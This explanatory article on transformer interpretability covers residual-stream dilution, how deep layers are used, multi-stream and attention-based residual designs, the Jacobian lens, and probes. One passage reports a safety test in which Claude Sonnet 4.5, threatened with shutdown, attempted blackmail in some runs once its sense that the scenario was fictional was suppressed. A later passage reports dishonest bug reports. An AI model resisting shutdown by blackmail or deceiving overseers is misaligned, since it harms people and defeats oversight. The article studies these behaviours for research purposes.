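Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every sublayer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current hidden state. Before update $k$, the hidden state has length $\sqrt{k}$, so the update turns it by $\arctan(1/\sqrt{k})$.

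| Update | Length of hidden state before it | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 45° |
| 4th | 2 | 27° |
| 25th | 5 | 11° |
| 100th | 10 | 6° |

To turn the hidden state by 45 degrees, the 100th update would have to be ten times as long. Csordás and colleagues explain that a model can compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI calls each layer's shrinking share "dilution".

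A small turn can still change the output a lot. Turning a hidden state 6 degrees directly towards a perpendicular token direction raises the cosine between them from 0 to about 0.1, which in Llama-2-70B is enough to give that token a score of nearly 14. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) also warns that a reduced contribution doesn't mean later layers have stopped computing useful information.

### What the second half adds

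Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of their main results come from the 70B Llama model and only ten random problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset.

They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the hidden state it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Norm growth alone would cause a gradual decline, as in the table above, so the sudden drop suggests training gave the two halves different roles.

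The cosine between a layer's update and the hidden state changed at the same depth. A negative cosine means the layer removes some of what is already in the hidden state, a positive one means it strengthens what is there, and one near zero suggests it adds something new. The cosine started near zero, was briefly positive, then was mostly negative until the middle of the model and positive from then on. But a layer that removes one feature and adds another also has a negative cosine, so this measure can miss new features, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge.

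They then skipped one layer s at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

Here $h$ is the sequence state in the normal run and $\bar h$ is the state in the run without layer $s$. They took the maximum over positions and prompts so that a layer the model rarely needs would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the updates from later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. The late layers therefore seem to affect the output substantially without depending much on one another. Norm growth also explains part of this result, because removing a short update from a long vector barely changes the direction of the next layer's input.

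Csordás and colleagues also tried skipping a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Some decline is inevitable, since only attention in the remaining layers can carry a change to later positions, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference between the halves. The logit lens's prediction also began to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on later tokens faded. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute results for later use.

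Qwen 3 32B was an exception because it used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently of what had happened at previous positions. From around layer 40, the model began to combine information across positions, mostly in a single layer. So not all transformers split at the halfway point. Protein models can also use depth unevenly. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 of them and found that a subset of layers often did most of the computation relevant to practical tasks.

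### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

If deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of their hidden states should be hard to predict from a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). They trained a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one and measured the error relative to the length of the large model's hidden state.

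Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. The result comes from one pair of models. The error also covers the whole hidden state, so a new computation that contributed only a small part of the vector would barely affect it.

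Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored better on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The extra layers may help by computing something new, but they could equally help by dividing the same computation into smaller steps.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

When a model solves a two-step problem within a single pass, the second step has to run in later layers than the first, because a layer's output can't reach an earlier layer. If models work this way, problems with more steps should use more layers.

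Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state at one position with an average hidden state, layer by layer, to see how deep into the model the answer still depended on that position. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the numbers needed for later steps didn't matter any deeper into the model than the other tokens. The result was less clear for a question that required two facts.

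They also calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. In a three-layer model, effects of 1, 1 and 0 give a score of 1.5, and equal effects give a score of 2. Using 20 examples for each level of difficulty, they found no increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required more facts.

Because this score counts only effects on later tokens, it would miss a difficult step that late layers carried out just before the model wrote the answer, unless later tokens also depended on that step. Written solutions can also spread the difficulty over more tokens, so that no single token needs more layers.

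*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on everyday reasoning, grade-school maths and competition maths. It defines effective depth as the layer where the cosine between a layer's update and the hidden state turns from negative to positive. This layer was usually 56 to 75% of the way through the model, regardless of model size or task. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either, so Hu and colleagues think their better results come from writing more steps.

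These results are weak evidence that models waste depth. If the percentage is constant, larger models still use more layers, about 42 to 46 of 64 in the largest compared with 16 to 20 of 28 in the smallest. Two other definitions, based on when the logit lens gets close to the final prediction, put the effective depth mostly between 75 and 97%. One of them put a small model's effective depth at layer 1 on grade-school maths but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

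Curth and colleagues designed their family-relations test to avoid some of these problems. The number of relations in the story, from two to ten, determines the difficulty, and the answer is a single token, so all the reasoning has to happen before the model writes anything. They used 100 stories of each length. In several of the larger models, the answer emerged at earlier layers for short stories, but most smaller models showed no such difference. The smaller models also did badly on the task, so they may not have been combining the relations at all.

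They also used activation patching to follow individual relations through the layers, with up to 30 stories per setting. They changed one word in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer. If this brought back the original answer, the model was still using the information at that position. In longer stories, the changed word stopped mattering at an earlier layer, which suggests the model had already passed the information on. The models therefore seem to start combining relations earlier when there are more of them. A measure like effective depth, which is meant to locate the layer where the model changes from one kind of processing to another, could easily miss this.

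Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer emerged in later layers for longer stories, and the models used more of their layers to combine relations. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer stories. The answer then emerged at about the same depth for every length, although patching still showed that more layers contributed on longer stories.

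Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but general language modelling may give them little opportunity to do so. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. Training an existing Llama model on the same material made little difference.

### Several streams instead of one

If dilution holds later layers back, a different way of accumulating updates might help. One option is hyper-connections, which DeepSeek-V4 uses. The model keeps several parallel streams, and at each sublayer it reads from them, writes to them and mixes them. According to *xHC* (2026), this improves pretraining significantly for modest extra computation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another four-stream model, which uses a modified form of the stabilized hyper-connections from *mHC*.

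Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. They calculated how many streams a sublayer effectively uses as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the weight on stream j. Equal weights on all four streams give 4, while a split of 70% and 30% between two streams gives 1.7. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

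Different streams mattered most at different depths. Most of the first 22 layers read mainly from two streams, and most of the remaining layers read mainly from the other two. After the first layer, the average cosine between two streams was 0.40, so they were far from copies of one another. In earlier findings from models with 120 and 360 million parameters, by contrast, a single stream dominated.

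Zhao and colleagues then restricted how the model could use its streams, without retraining it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and its average score on six benchmarks.

| Restriction | Increase in perplexity | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Read from only three streams | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Read from only two streams | 12.1% | −2.92 |
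| Write to only three streams | 2.7% | −0.05 |
| Write to only two streams | 14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in any layer | 42.3% | −3.28 |

Writing to only two streams hurt performance most on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 96% to 58%. Mixing between streams was important in the first half of the model and nearly useless in the second, though the late layers still read from the streams and write to them. Zhao and colleagues note that a newer design, Tencent's Hy4-preview, leaves out the mixing altogether. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams towards different objectives.

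### Attention over earlier layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the running sum with a weighted average. In the notation of González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, the input to sublayer l is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer i, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to one. The weights depend on a learned vector for each sublayer and on the earlier outputs themselves. In an ordinary residual stream, every output has a weight of 1, so the total tends to grow with depth. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest of its terms.

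Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models usually add up the outputs within blocks of layers and apply attention to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of four layers. In tests by the Kimi Team, the block version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a model with 48 billion parameters, it raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4, and the score on the broader MMLU exam from 73.5 to 74.6. The Kimi Team's later model K3 also uses attention residuals. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports a small but consistent improvement, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use.

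The Kimi Team also found that the lengths of the layers' outputs stayed bounded across depth. The gains may have come from reducing dilution that had limited the later layers, but they could also have come from letting each sublayer choose its own inputs. Neither the scores nor the lengths show that late layers now compute something new. Researchers would have to repeat the layer-skipping tests on these models to find out.

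Designs are still changing quickly. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo and Cai (2026) found that attention over earlier hidden states became nearly uniform in deep layers because those states were so similar. Attending to the changes between them instead lowered perplexity by 1.7 to 8.2% in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. They describe the original method as attending to cumulative hidden states, but the equation above uses separate outputs, so the size of the gain may depend on which version they compared. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) keeps addition but periodically rescales a wide outer stream. González-Martínez and colleagues keep the ordinary stream and add a separate memory that each sublayer can read. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, their design had lower perplexity than an ordinary transformer, mHC and attention residuals.

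### Reading layers without a single stream

A lens needs one vector of d numbers per position, and in a model with several streams it isn't obvious which vector to use. In the earlier example with two tokens, suppose one stream holds (1, 0), which points at A, and another holds (0, 1), which points at B. Their sum gives A and B equal scores, so a lens applied to the sum would show a tie. But a sublayer that reads from only one of these streams receives a vector that favours either A or B.

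Picking one of several similar streams isn't safe either. *Ablate and Rescue* tested this in a four-stream model with 781 million parameters by setting two streams to zero and then restoring one of them. Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, compared with 67% for stream 1. The model was weak, passing a knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so larger models may use their streams differently.

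With attention residuals, subtracting a sublayer's input from the next sublayer's input no longer shows what the sublayer added. Suppose the embedding is (1, 0) and the first sublayer outputs (0, 2). If the second sublayer gives each a weight of 0.5, its input is (0.5, 1), which favours B. Now suppose the second sublayer outputs (0, 0), and the third gives weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the embedding and the two outputs, in that order. The third sublayer's input is (0.7, 0.2), which favours A. A lens would show the prediction changing from B to A, although the second sublayer added nothing.

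*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that attention residuals keep each past output "individually addressable", whereas a running sum merges them. Researchers can therefore look up how much weight a late sublayer gives to each earlier output, or to each block total in the block version. They would still have to remove an output to find out whether the sublayer uses it. The design of González-Martínez and colleagues keeps an ordinary residual stream that a lens can decode, but the lens would miss whatever a sublayer gets from the separate memory.

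## How much of a hidden state is about words the model could say?

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions tied to words the model could say account for at most about a tenth of the variance in its hidden states. These include words it might say much later in the text, or only if someone asks. The part of the hidden state along these directions still has most of the measured influence on what the model can report and on the unspoken steps of its reasoning. Both findings come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026.

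### From a small change to a list of words

The logit lens treats a hidden state as if the remaining layers added nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what those layers do with it. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at position t after layer l. The change passes through the later layers, and attention can carry it to later positions. To first order, the final hidden state at each position t′ ≥ t changes by

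$$\delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, here a d × d matrix that differs from text to text because the layers are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over a thousand texts of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of a position t and the same or a later position t′:

$$J_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{texts}} \; \sum_{t \le t'} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}$$

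Here N is the number of Jacobians in the average. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text and leaves what a direction generally disposes the model to say. The final normalization and unembedding then turn the result into vocabulary scores:

$$\text{JLens}(h_l) = U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The difference matters when a layer stores something that no token direction uses yet. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the hidden state after layer 1 was (1, 0, 1), and layer 2 added twice the third coordinate to the second. The logit lens after layer 1 gives token A a score of 1 and token B a score of 0. For the J-lens,

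$$J_1 h_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

so B already leads with a score of 2.

The J-lens has no counterpart to the tuned lens's constant vector, because anything later layers add regardless of the text has a derivative of zero. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and without the constant vector, its readings nearly matched the logit lens's. In this model, at least, the tuned lens's early "guesses" came from that vector and hardly depended on the text.

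On a question that required the model to identify Mars and give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, and the logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" until about 58%. In each of six sets of prompts, the J-lens was also the best of the three at finding a known intermediate step, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. It was the worst at predicting the next token, which isn't its purpose.

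Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. In the paper's tests, versions of the J-lens that covered only the current position did little better than the logit lens.

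### A few vectors at a time

The rows of $UJ_l$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Like the token directions, they outnumber the dimensions of latent space and typically span all of it, so any hidden state is a weighted sum of them. To get a narrower category, Gurnee and colleagues allowed only a few vectors at a time and no negative weights. The J-space consists of every vector that one can write as

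$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad c_i \ge 0$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token i, S is a set of at most k tokens, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set, which a step-by-step search finds approximately. The remainder is everything else.

Despite its name, J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k tokens, rather than a linear subspace. Stretching a vector in a cone, or adding two of its vectors, gives another vector in the same cone. Suppose latent space has three dimensions, k is 2, and the J-lens vectors point along the three edges that meet in the corner of a room. J-space is then the floor and the two walls, each of which is a cone. Adding a vector on the floor to one on a wall usually gives a point in mid-air, and reversing a vector takes it out of the room. A linear subspace would contain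 both results.

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers added them one by one until the next improved the approximation of the hidden state less than a random direction did. The median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at around 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in hidden states beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, points out that this is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions or the information. A part of the hidden state that varies little can still matter a lot, as the weak directions of the unembedding do.

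Many of the active vectors seem to represent one shared topic together, so 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words ranked among the top 25 tokens at some middle layer within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far reached the top 25 at any middle layer at a given comma, and only one or two at a single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

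### Swapping one concept for another

Such a small part of the hidden state might have little effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another and let the model continue. For example, if a hidden state contains 3 units of the "soccer" vector and 0.5 of the "rugby" vector, the swap gives it 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby" and leaves the rest unchanged. When the vectors weren't at right angles, they first used a pseudoinverse to find the two amounts.

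They also needed concept vectors that did not come from the lens. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped in another item using J-lens vectors, the J-space part of the concept vectors, or the rest of the concept vectors. They scaled every change to the same length.

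A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers built these concept vectors from other prompts that implied the same intermediate step, and 10 to 15% of the vectors' variance lay in J-space.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed to match |
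|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the small effect of the rest depended mostly on later layers turning it back into J-lens vectors.

The naming results follow partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The two-step results are more informative, since the model never says "spider" or "ant". They would still be misleading if the "spider" vector contained some of the "8" vector. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so this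 check may not rule out overlapping vectors in every case.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, the order in which the calculation needs them. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so later layers were calculating with it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside J-space.

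The model can also use one J-lens vector to answer different questions. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the Chinese ones. But across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps never worked. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the vectors for number words may not match its representations of them.

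### Words that never reach the page

The J-lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly" in that sentence, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

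Such words can influence what the model does. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the vectors for words of this kind, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

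Training can change these unspoken words too. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task and asked for them, then tested it without asking for any. In reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. The training thus changed the model's behavior even when nobody asked for reflections, and on the first test it did so largely through J-space.

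### The same fact in two forms

A model can use a fact without using the J-lens vector for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in both kinds of task, but only some of the tasks depended on that vector.

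In another case, the lens showed numbers only when the model was asked for one. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

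A third experiment separated the two forms. The researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, and this raised "python" in the lens readings. They also removed the J-space part from a probe for real Python code. Real Python code moved the remaining probe strongly, but the instruction hardly affected it. The instruction had added the word while barely changing how the model represented the code.

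Both forms of a fact, the J-lens vector along token directions and the other form elsewhere in latent space, can affect the text the model writes. The model can use the J-lens vector to name the fact and to carry out steps that vary with the question, while the other form can support routine work such as continuing in Spanish. A vocabulary reading at a middle layer can therefore be correct and still miss the representation that a task relies on.

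To test this more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to output, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its word choice. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed far less than answers to two-step questions. The heaviest ablation made almost all of those answers wrong. The researchers also ran fourteen tasks.

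| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
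| Robust with written steps, much less so without | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a divide between automatic and flexible processing. Another interpretation fits about as well. The tasks where performance held up ask the model to choose an answer or copy it from the prompt, while those where it dropped mostly ask the model to produce something new. The trivia result is hard to reconcile with the first interpretation, because the paper elsewhere lists one-step factual recall among automatic tasks. The maths result fits both, since a model that writes down its intermediate steps doesn't have to keep them in its hidden states.

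### Between 38% and 92% of depth

J-space exists at every layer, but the results above mostly concern a band from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues located this band with several measurements. Before the band, the lens's scores look random. Within it, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token often stays the same from one position to the next. After the band, the lens mostly shows the token the model is about to write. The band ends close to the depth at which Llama-2-70B switched from English to Chinese in Wendler and colleagues' translation study, which was 88%.

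All these measurements depend on the J-lens, so its failures could have affected the band. The average Jacobian may approximate the remaining layers badly when there are many of them. Early layers might then contain words the model could report, but in a form the lens can't read. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this possibility from early layers having no such content.

They therefore ran a test that doesn't need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they completed the sentence with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

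$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

As α increased from 0 to 1, the hidden state at that position moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. In the early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near its value for one country and then jumped to its value for the other at a threshold. With evenly balanced mixtures, it settled near one country's value in some sentences and near the other's in the rest.

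This is good evidence that something changes around the start of the band, though the change is gradual. The jump became sharper between about 21% and 42% of depth. It appeared in both the J-space part and the rest, and was slightly sharper in the J-space part. The test shows only that early layers haven't yet settled on one country, so they may still contain reportable words.

### The workspace comparison

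The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed to explain why people can report and reason with only some of what their brains process. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. The comparison is about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

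The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's best-known neural version, find the parallels extensive. In their part of the commentary, they note that the model can report J-space contents, that these contents are limited in capacity and used in many different tasks, and that they are separate from automatic processing. They find it especially interesting that the structure arose in training without anyone designing it.

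They also asked for stronger evidence, and several of the experiments came from their exchanges with Anthropic. They had objected that a workspace should admit a concept either fully or not at all, which the mixed embeddings later tested. Another experiment used sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre that implied France. After the "France" vector was removed in the early part of the band, the model could still name the country described. But when it had to name any other country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. Avoiding a word therefore seems to depend on an early J-space representation that isn't needed for naming it.

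A further test used word sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as a sequence that starts with "violin" and ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space contents made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences between the brain's workspace and J-space. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialized neurons with long connections, while J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. Brain activity also loops back through earlier areas, whereas a transformer's layers run once for each token. But attention gives the model access to all earlier positions, so its workspace doesn't have to keep everything it will need later.

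Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, are more cautious in the same collection. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form a unified system, because the J-lens could be picking out vectors that have little in common except their effect on later words.

This objection applies to the evidence that J-space contents are broadcast. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as they did random directions, and hardly amplified the output vectors of single neurons. But we should expect a method that looks for directions with large effects on the output to find directions that later layers amplify.

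The evidence from attention is harder to explain this way. The researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in the band that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had injected into its hidden states fell from 54% to 9%, and it did not fall when they switched off the random heads. A shared mechanism therefore seems to carry these vectors between positions. Butlin and colleagues regard this as only suggestive, because the scores are averages and the heads might carry only parts of J-space.

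### Corrected lenses and other models

Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so the J-lens can at best show "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, then corrected for how hidden states vary in general. The template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens's fell sharply. Swapping its vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

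Even for single tokens, the average Jacobian is noisy. The R-lens reduces the noise by computing Jacobians with layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified way of passing influence backwards through the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include this change in their J++ lens and also address a second problem, that some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe the method in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the results:

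$$J_l^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\, J_{l,i}$$

The weights $w_{l,i}$ are fitted so that the lens shows the intermediate step in practice questions, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The main effect of the fitting is to discard clusters with poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Its weights were chosen for finding such steps, so a test on a different task is useful. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours and used lenses to decode how the training had changed the weights. The J++ lens ranked a word naming the behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The original J-lens usually did better within individual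 layers, but rarely when the researchers combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them.

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so replications on open models matter. Nanda reports that his team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Space* repeats the spider reading on Google's Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The reading alone doesn't show that Gemma uses the word to count the legs. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read. But he suspects that some finer structural findings, including the capacity estimates and the layer band, may not hold for other models.

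## What does a hidden state hold that a vocabulary reading misses?

No single word expresses much of what a hidden state contains. A hidden state can include facts about the input that are irrelevant to the next token, and signals that set the confidence of a prediction without changing which token ranks first. Researchers look for such content with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and, since May 2026, natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in whole sentences.

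### Probing for facts nobody asked about

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build a probe for the colour of an object in a picture, the researcher collects hidden states, labels each with the colour, and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

gives the right colour a high probability. W has one row per colour, much as the unembedding has one row per token. If the probe also works on new pictures, the hidden states contain the colour in a form that weighted sums can extract.

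In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out how much of this information survives to the output. They gave pictures to three models that accept images and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue cylinder. The pictures were photographs and 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, some of them blurred or noisy. A yes-or-no answer needs one bit of information, so nearly everything else about the scene is irrelevant.

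The researchers trained separate probes on the hidden state behind the answer, on the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, and on different numbers of final vocabulary scores. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the computer-generated scenes:

| What the probe could use | Colour of the object | Material | Size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
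| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No", all layers | 62% | 69% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final scores for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final scores for just over 70 tokens | 85% | 71% | 81% | 1.27 |
| The same, with only the top 20 scores visible | 45% | 60% | 66% | 1.58 |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

The final scores for 70-odd tokens were about as informative as the same number of scores from the lens, which cover two tokens across all layers. The table omits shape because the question always named it, so a probe could have picked it up from the text. The question sometimes named colour too, but probes could also recover properties of the object that it didn't mention, though less accurately than those it did. With photographs, when the question was about something else, a probe could tell whether a person was present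 with 94% accuracy from the hidden state, 73% from the 70-odd scores, and no better than chance from the scores for "Yes" and "No".

About 70 token scores are therefore enough to recover much of what someone reading only the top few tokens would miss. Colour may have been especially easy to recover if some of the 70 or so tokens were colour words.

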